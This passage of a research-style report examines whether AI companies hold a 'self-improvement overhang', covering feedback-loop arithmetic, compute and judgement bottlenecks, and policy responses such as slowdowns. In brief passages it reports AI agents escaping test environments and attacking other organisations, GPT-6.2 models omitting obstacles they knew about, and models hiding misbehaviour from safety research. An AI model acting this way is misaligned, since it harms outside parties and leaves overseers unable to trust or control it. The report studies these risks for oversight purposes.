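Nobody has measured the third quantity directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56. The feedback is therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration.

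Feedback below the threshold can still add a lot. If the product is 0.56, one improvement eventually leads to a total of about 2.3 improvements, counting itself, by the same arithmetic as for Yudkowsky's reactor.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer was very likely an overestimate, and note that research depends on more than people's work. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a fourfold uplift makes R&D about 2.1 times as fast, which is only 5% per point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If uplift doubled from 2 to 4 over the last five points, for example, the latest rate would be close to the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising, and say a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

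The conclusion also depends heavily on r. If r is 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues report, each point has to raise research effort by only about 8%, so the 9% estimate would be high enough. But there is also reason to think r is below 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency isn't, r is lower than the paper assumes.

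Cunningham and colleagues published on 15 September 2026, about seven weeks before METR's assessment, which would probably not have changed their answer. If AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, that speedup spread over the same 16 points is only about 3% per point, or 7% if progress rises with the square root of effort, as in the first worked case. However, METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration has grown since late 2025, which fits Cunningham and colleagues' view that the feedback is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues likewise think that AI's help with research has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

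### When better use changes more than the speed

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, distinguishes fast progress from strong feedback using a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

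In Burtsev's basic model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. A company can therefore progress very quickly with a reproduction number below 1, or pass 1 before anyone notices a change of pace. This agrees with the standard model, in which raising k doesn't change r.

But some overhangs would change the reproduction number. Suppose it is 0.8 because only half of the possible gains from AI reach the next model, while the rest are lost to slow reviews or unmerged code. If the company raises that share to 70%, the number rises to 1.12. The standard model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that AI already does all the research. While people still do part of the research, getting more out of AI on tasks it already does produces a jump. Giving AI kinds of work that people used to do also makes research respond more strongly to each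 later improvement in AI.

The time an improvement takes to feed back into research limits how quickly AI progress can accelerate. In Burtsev's model, if the number is 1.5 and this takes half a year, the effect of an improvement can't double faster than about every ten months, however many chips the company adds. According to Ord, if the time it takes to go around the loop once, which he calls the generation time, stays fixed, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite by a definite date. An overhang in scaffolds would feed back into research much faster than one that requires a new training run, because a company can give every agent a better scaffold within days.

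Self-amplifying progress may also be temporary. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1, then falls back well before AGI because research gets harder. AGI still arrives after about 13 years instead of 24. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates aren't forecasts.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another kind of temporary acceleration, a "growth spurt", which happens when AI helps with only some of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it free would save only another 5 percentage points. The early gains look like the start of a lasting acceleration, but further improvements to that process can save little more. Today's agents are best at work that a computer can score, so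 using an overhang in them would more likely cause a growth spurt than a lasting acceleration.

### Reasoning training as a precedent

AI companies may already have used up one overhang. Starting in 2024, they trained reasoning models with a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from the attempts that succeed.

Epoch AI linked reasoning models to a one-off jump in scores followed by a steeper trend. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' scores and checked how well each predicted those of later models. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well on individual measures.

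The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so the speed-up may have been much smaller in other fields.

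The rapid gains from reinforcement learning may have come from an overhang. Companies already had capable language models and plenty of chips but lacked a working method. They also used little computing power for this kind of training at first, so they could increase it very quickly. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have since grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of computing budgets. One would expect an overhang to produce fast growth and then a slowdown, because the stock of unused gains is limited.

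On the other hand, a model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds. If the models of 2022 were too weak for that, reasoning training became useful only shortly before companies adopted it, and few gains had gone unused. Researchers could test this by giving a 2022 model today's reasoning training, using only the computing power that developers had at the time. A large improvement would show that the gain had been available for about two years before companies adopted the training. Epoch AI also notes that companies began using more computing power to answer questions at around the time they adopted it, so the training can't account for all the gains.

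The one-off jump was probably at least partly an overhang. The steeper trend is harder to classify, because companies were also putting more resources into the new method each year. The expected slowdown hadn't appeared in the ECI by September 2026, when the best public model was slightly above the trend of the previous two years. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or other gains, perhaps including some from AI's help with research, had made up for its slowdown.

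Reasoning training is an imperfect precedent for a self-improvement overhang because it improved the models themselves. In the growth model, improving the models is a jump in A, while using existing models better for research is a jump in k. If r is below 1, a jump in A slows further growth because it uses up some of the easier ideas. The episode still shows that leading companies can miss a large gain until someone finds the right method, and that progress can then stay faster for more than a year.

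### Sudden or gradual use

If companies use the same overhang slowly, it can look like an ordinary slowdown to an outsider. In the first worked case, suppose k still rises fourfold, but steadily over two years. Research gets harder faster than the company learns to use its models, so growth never exceeds its starting rate. It falls by a third, compared with 58% if the company never uses the overhang. Software improves 9-fold over the two years, compared with 14-fold if the company uses the overhang at once and about 6-fold if it never does.

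In the second case, gradual use still raises growth to about four times its starting rate after two years, compared with more than six times if the company uses everything at once. When r is above 1, a slow start delays fast growth but doesn't prevent it.

Most overhangs would probably fall between these extremes. If partial versions of a gain are profitable, as Christiano argues, companies will take much of it in steps. Staff also need time to change their habits, and managers to trust agents with more work. But OpenAI's 100-fold shift of computing power towards coding agents took only six months, so large companies can change how they work fairly quickly. The most sudden jump would come from a single piece of software that all of a company's agents share, such as a much better memory system. The company could install it everywhere in a day, without retraining its staff or models.

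### One leading company or several

If only one company finds a way to use the overhang, r determines whether its lead shrinks or grows. Suppose two companies start level, one raises k fourfold, and the other copies the method six months later. With the exponents from the first case, the leader's software is 1.6 times as good as its rival's at six months and 1.3 times as good a year after that. With the exponents from the second case, it is 2.8 times as good at six months and 4.9 times as good a year after that. The leader stays ahead after both companies adopt the method because its better software gives it more research effort.

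A constant lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability when progress speeds up. A rival six months behind has software half as good as the leader's if software becomes twice as good every six months, but only a quarter as good if that takes three months. Ord warns that self-improvement could lead to a winner-take-all outcome by widening the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind.

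When several companies find the method at about the same time, none gains a large lead, but the whole industry speeds up. Burtsev shows that companies can also amplify one another's progress. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own. If each also gets an effect of 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the number for the pair is 1.1, which is above the threshold that neither company reaches alone.

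In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, an open group of developers takes 2.8 years to get from AGI to systems far beyond it, while closed laboratories take 6.1 years. The open group is faster despite putting in 20% less research effort. So sharing a method for using an overhang would shrink the leader's advantage, but it could also help the industry reach a threshold that no single company would have reached.

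## What could limit the gains from automated research?

AI can speed up most of a research project and still make the whole project only two or three times as fast, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Limited computing power for experiments and the need for human judgement are most likely to keep an overhang small. Shortages of training data, the work of checking results and diminishing returns would mostly make the gains from an overhang arrive more slowly or fade sooner.

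### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 70 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes 7 days and the other 30 days don't change, so the project takes 37 days and runs 2.7 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 30 days, a speed-up of 3.3 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

As AI gets faster, the share of the work it can't help with starts to matter more than its speed on the rest. If AI became 100 times as fast as a person instead of ten, the overall speed-up in this example would rise only from 2.7 times to 3.3 times. If AI stayed ten times as fast but could help with 85 of the 100 days of work, the speed-up would rise to 4.3 times.

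This calculation assumes that a project needs each kind of work in fixed proportions, but researchers can often substitute one kind for another. When code is quick to write, they can try ten rough versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about one. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace another.

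The same idea applies to research labour, L, and the computing power for experiments, K. With equal weights, a standard formula for research output is:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula, which here is the square root of L × K. Suppose AI raises labour tenfold while the number of chips stays the same. At σ = 1, output rises 3.2-fold, and more labour would keep raising it. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so output is 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5), or only 1.8 times what it was, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

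A shortage of chips can limit research more than a shortage of researchers' time. Researchers who save time on coding can spend it on whatever is holding up the project, but they can't turn it into chips. If labour and chips had to be used in fixed proportions, ten times as much labour with the same number of chips would bring no gain.

### What eight times as much code implies

In a note from July 2026, Kwa used these formulas to estimate uplift at Anthropic. He started from the company's report that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and asked how much more research that would let each of them do. His simplest version makes four assumptions:

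- Coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, which is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.
- A line of code is as useful now as it was then, and no wordier.
- AI doesn't help with anything except coding.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done.

A Cobb-Douglas production function then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This barely changes with the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work. If σ is 0.5, faster coding leads researchers to spend more of their time on other work, so AI must make coding 23 times as fast for code output to rise eightfold, and the uplift is 2.75. If σ is 2, they spend 83% of their time coding, AI needs to make it only 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.91. When Kwa assumes AI helps less with important code than with unimportant code, he gets 2.3 to 2.7. His central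 estimate is about 2.5.

The weakest assumption is that the new code is as good as the old. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, the uplift falls to around 2. He doubts that wordiness explains much more. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. That figure rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8.

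His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into one number. Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. The amount of useful code would then have risen only about 2.5-fold, and Cobb-Douglas would give an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's point about timing doesn't resolve this objection, because people may write more code of little value as code gets easier to produce.

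Kwa's figure of 2.5 would make R&D about 1.65 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, and Rush's figures would make it about 1.3 times as fast. METR's benchmark data led to similar numbers, about 1.6 from the main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration and 1.3 from the lower one. The code figures are therefore consistent with both estimates and don't settle which is right.

Kwa calculates that code output could at most have doubled if researchers had to keep coding and other work in strictly fixed proportions, so they must have some freedom to substitute coding for other work. This result concerns how people divide their own time, not how well their work can replace chips, so it isn't evidence that bottlenecks are weak.

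### Experiments need chips

Of the limits on gains from automated research, computing power for experiments most directly affects the size of an overhang. An idea for training a model is worth little until someone tests it, and METR (2026) notes that experiments make up a substantial share of the cost of frontier AI research.

Greenblatt's rule is a Cobb-Douglas formula, so it puts no limit on how much labour alone can speed up R&D. But if we keep his weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and lower σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, to 0.5, AI labour can make R&D at most 2.2 times as fast with the same chips. If AI already makes Anthropic's progress 1.6 times as fast, Anthropic's overhang could be at most about 1.4 (2.2 divided by 1.6).

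Some of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI may have come from increased computing power. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to increase their computing power in proportion, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. For example, if AI doubled the researchers' output and Anthropic also doubled their computing power, the pace of progress would double by Greenblatt's rule. AI's help alone would have raised it by 46%.

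This reasoning starts from an incentive, so its strength depends on how much computing power Anthropic's researchers actually gained, and METR's published findings don't settle that. If Tadepalli is right, part of Anthropic's acceleration required extra chips, so other companies couldn't copy that part just by using their models better.

Nobody has a good measurement of σ here. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence for it shaky. One difficulty is that some improvements show a benefit only in large models, so researchers can't find them with small experiments. The Chinese company DeepSeek's work supports both sides. Better algorithms let it train a strong model with relatively few chips, but Epoch AI found that its most effective innovations work best at large scale.

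Ho also thinks automated researchers could plausibly work around the shortage by designing smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early or getting more work out of each chip. Such savings speed up research more when σ is lower. If σ = 0.5 and AI already makes R&D 1.6 times as fast, halving the computing power each experiment needs would raise the pace by another 56%, compared with 37% under Greenblatt's rule.

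Computing power is also tripling every year, according to Kwa, and by Greenblatt's rule that raises the pace 1.6-fold without any extra help from AI. But companies can't safely buy chips much faster than their revenue grows. Amodei has said that a company could go bankrupt if it plans for tenfold growth in a year and gets fivefold.

Therefore, if σ is well below 1 and nobody finds a way to run experiments with much less compute, a shortage of chips would leave hardly any overhang, at least until the company gets more chips. If σ is close to 1, there could be a large overhang despite the shortage, but researchers would need a very large uplift to use it.

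### Data and training environments

Better models need training material, which increasingly includes simulated environments where a model attempts a task repeatedly and gets a reward when it succeeds. The people interviewed in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* disagree about whether AI can produce enough of this material without waiting for humans.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks that problems such as gathering training data could stretch out a takeoff by several years. AI research involves many skills that people learn on the job, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters, and most of that knowledge has never been written down. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work so that AI systems could learn from the recordings.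 In his scenario, it would take months to collect enough of them, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and researchers would need more time to work out how to do it.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several frontier companies. He says human expertise is the main constraint. Some of his company's environments train models to withstand prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Only people who are good at such attacks can design the tasks, and there are few of them to hire. He warns that anyone who goes too fast will "just produce slop." McIntyre has a commercial interest in describing this expertise as scarce, because he sells it, but he would also benefit from making environments faster.

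Davidson is more optimistic. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than a self-driving car needs, so it must be possible to learn much more efficiently. He expects AI researchers to work out how to do this fairly soon. Data for AI research is also unusually easy to produce, because a computer can check whether code works and AI companies already employ the human experts. A model can write thousands of mathematics problems, and software can discard the ones with incorrect answers. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and some people guess that they use around 20% of their computing power to generate data.

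Both sides have evidence for the part of the problem they emphasise. Training on the practice tasks from *Frontis-MA1* raised a model's scores a lot, but all of those tasks had a scoring script. Reed has in mind something closer to deciding correctly to abandon a two-month project, and there is no comparable supply of examples of that.

Today's models could have an overhang even if training data is short, because better scaffolds and better ways to divide work among agents need no new data. But if the faster research team still has to wait for experts to build environments, the next model arrives only a little sooner and the feedback loop is weaker. A data shortage would also delay any gain that requires retraining an existing model to do research.

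### Research judgement

Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of Anthropic's research that the company measured, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In more than 90% of the company's research, Claude does at least large chunks of the work under close direction. Where it "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

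The human part of the research process can be hard to remove. The blogger technologik argues in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that once AI does 95% of a process, the other 5% can set the speed, whether it is taste, creativity or bureaucracy. By Amdahl's law, a 5% share caps the speed-up at 20 times, far above anything AI companies have achieved. A 30% share caps it at 3.3 times, which would soon start to matter.

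Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives a reason to expect a fairly large human share. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that agents are good at improving one metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many metrics at once. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, he estimates that over 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents did the engineering well but chose research directions badly.

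People also have trouble providing the judgement that many agents need. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but that only some people can make good use of 30 or 40, and that hardly anyone could come up with 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day.

The human share and the supply of chips together limit the overhang. The table shows the most AI could speed up R&D if it instantly did everything outside the human share. It assumes a fixed supply of chips, fixed proportions between human and AI work, and Greenblatt's weights.

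| Share of researchers' work that AI can't speed up | Largest speed-up if σ = 1 | Largest speed-up if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| None | No limit | 2.2 |

If the share is 30% and σ is 0.5, a company that AI already makes 1.6 times as fast would have nothing left to gain. If the share is 5% and σ is 1, there would be room for an overhang of about 3.2. Both cases seem possible on current evidence, so estimates of a very large overhang depend on optimistic assumptions about the share and σ, neither of which is settled.

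If today's models lack judgement, using them more cleverly won't supply it, and the overhang is smaller to that extent. But a company with enough chips might redesign its research to depend less on judgement, for instance by testing a hundred mediocre ideas instead of choosing one good one. technologik describes how Indian drug makers in the 1990s got round the West's research bottlenecks by inventing far cheaper manufacturing methods, which took years of trial and adaptation. A gain that requires reorganising a whole company may be real but arrive too slowly to count as an overhang.

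### The cost of checking

Someone also has to check whether an agent's work is right. Suppose a task takes a researcher 10 hours by hand. Checking an agent's attempt takes 2 hours, and one attempt in five is so bad that the researcher has to do the task from scratch. The researcher then spends an average of 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 hours per task, so the uplift is 2.5 however fast the agent works. An agent that never failed would raise the uplift to 5, and to get beyond that, the researcher would have to spend less time checking.

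Checking agents' work gets harder as the number of agents grows. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. If 3,000 people supervised them (a made-up number), each person would have about ten agents, and reading each agent's work for five minutes an hour would take about 50 minutes of every hour. Kwa points out that if AI speeds up coding enough, researchers will no longer have time to read the code at all, which could let it bloat.

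Monitoring agents for dangerous behaviour also slows research somewhat. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic uses 6% to 12% of its computing power for safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. By Greenblatt's rule, losing 12% of the computing power for experiments slows R&D by about 6%. Because this monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour, it can miss a badly designed experiment run by a well-behaved agent.

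Software can do much of the checking. Weco's AIDE² experiments used hidden test data to check results, which took none of the researchers' time. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations could also help if they turn out to recognise good papers as well as bad ones.

Checking the work of today's models reduces how much they can speed up research, so any estimate of the overhang should subtract that loss. But companies can improve their tests without a better model. A company that learned which results it can safely leave unchecked would get more out of its existing agents, and this may be one of the more realistic ways to use an overhang. It would probably happen gradually, because managers have to see an agent get many things right before they stop checking its work.

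### Diminishing returns

Lambert agrees that AI systems are already improving AI systems. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because he expects friction to waste more of the effort as companies add more agents and computing power. A runaway loop would require three things: models must keep improving their successors, each round must bring larger gains than the last, and the loop must not lose efficiency as it runs. He thinks friction will undermine all three.

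Repetition could limit the gains, because copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. If every agent picks at random from 50 equally likely ideas, ten agents will come up with about 9 different ideas, a hundred with about 43, and a thousand with all 50. Developers can reduce the overlap by giving agents different papers to read or different strategies to follow, but they or another model must come up with those differences.

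Another possible limit is that the measured gains may not be the ones that matter. An agent can make a model better at predicting text without making it more useful, let alone better at research. Lambert remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to have a larger effect, but not to replace top researchers soon.

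Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, and that progress would look more linear than exponential in hindsight. METR's finding about Anthropic fits the first prediction and is consistent with the second, because a one-time improvement in companies' whole way of working could produce a year of fast progress. But the second prediction is hard to test without a unit of progress. A straight line on Epoch AI's index represents exponential growth in the efficiency of algorithms, so both sceptics and people who believe in rapid progress could cite the same chart as support.

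technologik expects returns to diminish within any one paradigm, meaning a general approach such as reasoning training. Current systems seem strong at exploiting an approach that people have already found and less likely to invent the next one. Reed has the same doubt about automated researchers. technologik also gives the obvious reply, which is that sufficiently capable AI might find the new approach and so escape the diminishing returns. Nothing in today's tests shows an agent doing this, but people manage it only every few years, so a lack of examples over a few months means little.

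Diminishing returns mainly affect how soon the faster pace fades after a company uses the overhang. They don't show that companies have run out of gains. Lambert himself describes companies as still picking the low-hanging fruit, which is what one would expect if there were an overhang.

### METR saw no major bottleneck

METR looked for limits like these inside Anthropic. In the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, it reports no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It also saw no strong diminishing returns and concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. These findings count for more because METR says a marked acceleration would have surprised it, given diminishing returns and how much progress depends on more computing power.

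METR has little confidence in this assessment. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data, and METR says it may be missing important ones. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from seeing what changed METR's mind. Mowshowitz's summary, that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way", sounds more confident than METR's assessment.

A limit can slow research a great deal without preventing progress. If σ is 0.5, a fixed supply of chips would stop AI from ever making R&D more than 2.2 times as fast, but models would keep improving. Anthropic will also add chips over the next 12 months. A forecast for that period includes them, but an overhang doesn't, because it consists of what the company could do with the chips it already has.

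METR's list omits research judgement and the effort of checking results. Outside tests suggest that today's agents are weakest in these two areas, and a company can't fix either by buying more chips or data. In a 2025 essay in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the debate over fast software progress needs experiments because its data are less reliable than most people realise. A company could run a useful experiment by giving similar research teams of its own the same agents but different amounts of computing power and human supervision. If extra computing power helped far more than extra supervision, computing power would be the tighter limit.

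## How should developers and governments respond to a possible overhang?

Hurrying to use an overhang makes sense only if someone would otherwise use it all at once. Slowing down gives safety work more time, but holding back research agents while models keep improving would enlarge the overhang. To choose between these policies, governments need to know how much ability is going unused, and companies publish almost nothing that would show this.

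### The case for early use

OpenAI made a version of the argument for speed in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. Many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, rather than arrive later or improve quickly. They expected that coordination would be easier if AGI came sooner, and that the first AGI would have less surplus computing power to use. Gradual improvement would also let people and institutions learn from each step while the stakes were still fairly low.

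The same reasoning applies to a self-improvement overhang. As an invented example, suppose a new model arrives each year and raises the fastest achievable pace of research by half. A company that learns to use each model as it arrives works at 1, 1.5 and 2.25 times its original pace in three successive years. A company that changes nothing for two years and then learns everything at once goes straight from 1 to 2.25. The first company has a year at 1.5 to find out what goes wrong before it reaches 2.25.

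Early use could also stop one company from suddenly pulling ahead, because its rivals would already have taken the easy gains. But this works only if the methods spread, because a company that finds a gain early and keeps it secret would still pull ahead.

Some evidence suggests that institutions respond to small steps. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill in 2024 that included an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to work out how to require one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He was responding to incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. Those incidents were public, but nobody outside a company sees its research speed up, so governments learn little when a company takes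 such gains early unless it reports them.

### What early use costs

Using each model early brings dangers forward. In the example above, the company that does so makes 2.5 years' worth of progress in the first two years, while the company that waits makes 2. After its sudden jump, the company that waited needs a little under three months to catch up. Facing dangers that much sooner may be worthwhile in exchange for a year of practice. But if the company that waited never found the better methods, it would need six months to catch up, and there would have been no jump to avoid. In both cases, feedback would bring dangers forward even more, because faster research also delivers the next model sooner.

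The argument for deliberate early use depends on what would otherwise happen to the unused gain. If Christiano is right, competitors will take a profitable gain in steps without any encouragement. If Yudkowsky is right about a threshold beyond which improvements become self-sustaining, early use gets AI there sooner. Deliberate early use helps most between these cases, when companies are overlooking a gain that one of them will eventually find all at once. Some expensive, slow and unfashionable research ideas may offer such gains, but nobody can identify them in advance with much confidence.

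Using up one overhang can create another. OpenAI's concern in 2023 was partly about surplus chips, but successful AI products then attracted the money for gigawatt data centres. Software gains have a similar effect. If a better method cuts the computing power needed to run a model to a quarter, the same chips can run four times as many research agents, which the company then has to learn to manage.

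Institutions may not adapt fast enough even to gradual change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that it already takes years to understand a new technology and develop a response. The paper warns that faster AI progress could push governments into overly broad or unenforceable restrictions, although it might also spur them to make useful reforms.

### The case for slowing down

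In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, ETV Bharat reported. He thinks recent advances come mainly from AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and suggested METR.

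OpenAI's leaders have moved towards a similar position. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours stronger safeguards and coordinated slowdowns when companies need time to build confidence in those safeguards, according to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. OpenAI's proposals of 9 September called for clear criteria for when to slow or stop the development of new models, according to Arab 48's *"أوبن إيه آي" تحذر من مخاطر التطوير الذاتي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet and should wait until it can be done safely. This position still allows a lot of automation with people involved, and an overhang could already exist there.

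Security is another reason for restraint. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that research agents have an insider's access to a company's code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one agent could subtly influence future AI systems. A company that suddenly gave agents far more of its research would increase this risk before its security team had time to adjust.

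The effect of a slowdown on an overhang depends on what slows down. Suppose AI makes research 1.6 times as fast and could make it 2.4 times as fast. The overhang is the ratio of the two, 1.5. If companies hold their use of research agents at its current level for a year while new models raise the achievable speed-up to 3.2, the overhang grows to 2, and ending the freeze could double the pace of research. If companies also stop training stronger models, the overhang grows only as fast as people find better ways to use the existing ones. A slowdown meant to reduce the risk of a sudden jump should therefore cover training as well as the use of agents, and end in stages.

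### Objections to a slowdown

US President Donald Trump has called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy" and wants faster development because of competition from China, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Amodei partly accepts the point about China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

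This gives the United States a reason to speed up first and slow down later. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that if the required lead is always larger than the current one, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down. An overhang makes this worse because using it would be one of the quickest ways to extend a lead.

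Rough estimates suggest that American AI companies could slow down for a while without losing their lead over Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American companies' work. If American companies slowed by a third and Chinese progress kept its current pace, a lead of six and a half months would last about a year and a half. It would probably last longer than that, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. The article predicts that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

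An overhang makes that conclusion less secure. Inventing a better scaffold takes far fewer chips than training a better model, so a company short of chips could find such a scaffold while its rivals hold back. The company would still need chips to run many research agents and test their ideas.

Others accept the risk but doubt that governments can help. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from early 2026, acknowledges that the public is mostly relying on faith that the companies will make automated research go well. But it opposes imposing safety standards at that point, because its author doubts that policymakers could design good ones. This objection is stronger against detailed rules about how companies do research than against a duty to report what they are doing.

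### Does automation favour capabilities over safety?

Automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research. Chan and colleagues think this could happen because safety is harder to measure. For example, if a model hides its misbehaviour, researchers may not be able to tell whether a new training method made it safer or just better at hiding it. Their claim has some support, since agents do best on work that can be scored reliably.

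A small difference in how much of the work a computer can score can greatly change how much agents speed it up. Suppose a computer can score 80% of capabilities work but only 50% of safety work, and agents do the scored part ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, capabilities work then goes about 3.6 times as fast and safety work about 1.8 times. To keep its original balance between the two, a company would need to roughly double its ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff.

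However, some safety problems do have scores. Anthropic's agents far outscored two human researchers on one such problem, how well a weak model can supervise a strong one. But people had already designed the score, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. So the obstacle seems to be finding scores that also reflect progress outside the test. A company that wants agents to do more safety research could assign its best people to finding such scores.

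OpenAI's stated plan is to build automated researchers that work under human supervision and to use each generation of models to make the next one safer and easier to control, not only more capable, according to Arab 48. This is the most attractive way to use an overhang, because the extra research would reduce the danger that the overhang creates. The plan has at least two weaknesses:

- The same tools usually work for both kinds of research. A scaffold that runs safety experiments well will probably run capabilities experiments well, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers may spend the time they save on capabilities.
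- Safety results are often hard to check, so people have to trust what the agents report, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models sometimes left out obstacles they knew about.

A company can make the plan more credible by reserving a fixed share of the computing power its research agents use for safety work and publishing that share. It could also give new research tools to its safety teams first, but a head start of a few weeks wouldn't achieve much if safety work benefits only half as much from the tools as capabilities work does.

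### What should companies measure?

A company's current rate of progress doesn't show how much faster it could progress. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI research automation, its effect on progress and people's ability to oversee it. Some of these would help detect an overhang, although they weren't designed for that.

| Metric | What it could show about an overhang |
|---|---|
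| 1. Scores on AI research tests | A lower limit on what models can do |
| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | What models can do, and how much good teamwork adds |
| 3. How often oversight catches deliberate sabotage | Whether wider use would be safe |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Whether wider use would be safe |
| 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Current speed |
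| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Current use |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Current use |
| 8. Automatic records of how researchers spend their time | Current use, and the work people still do |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work at each level of oversight | Whether people check more than they need to |
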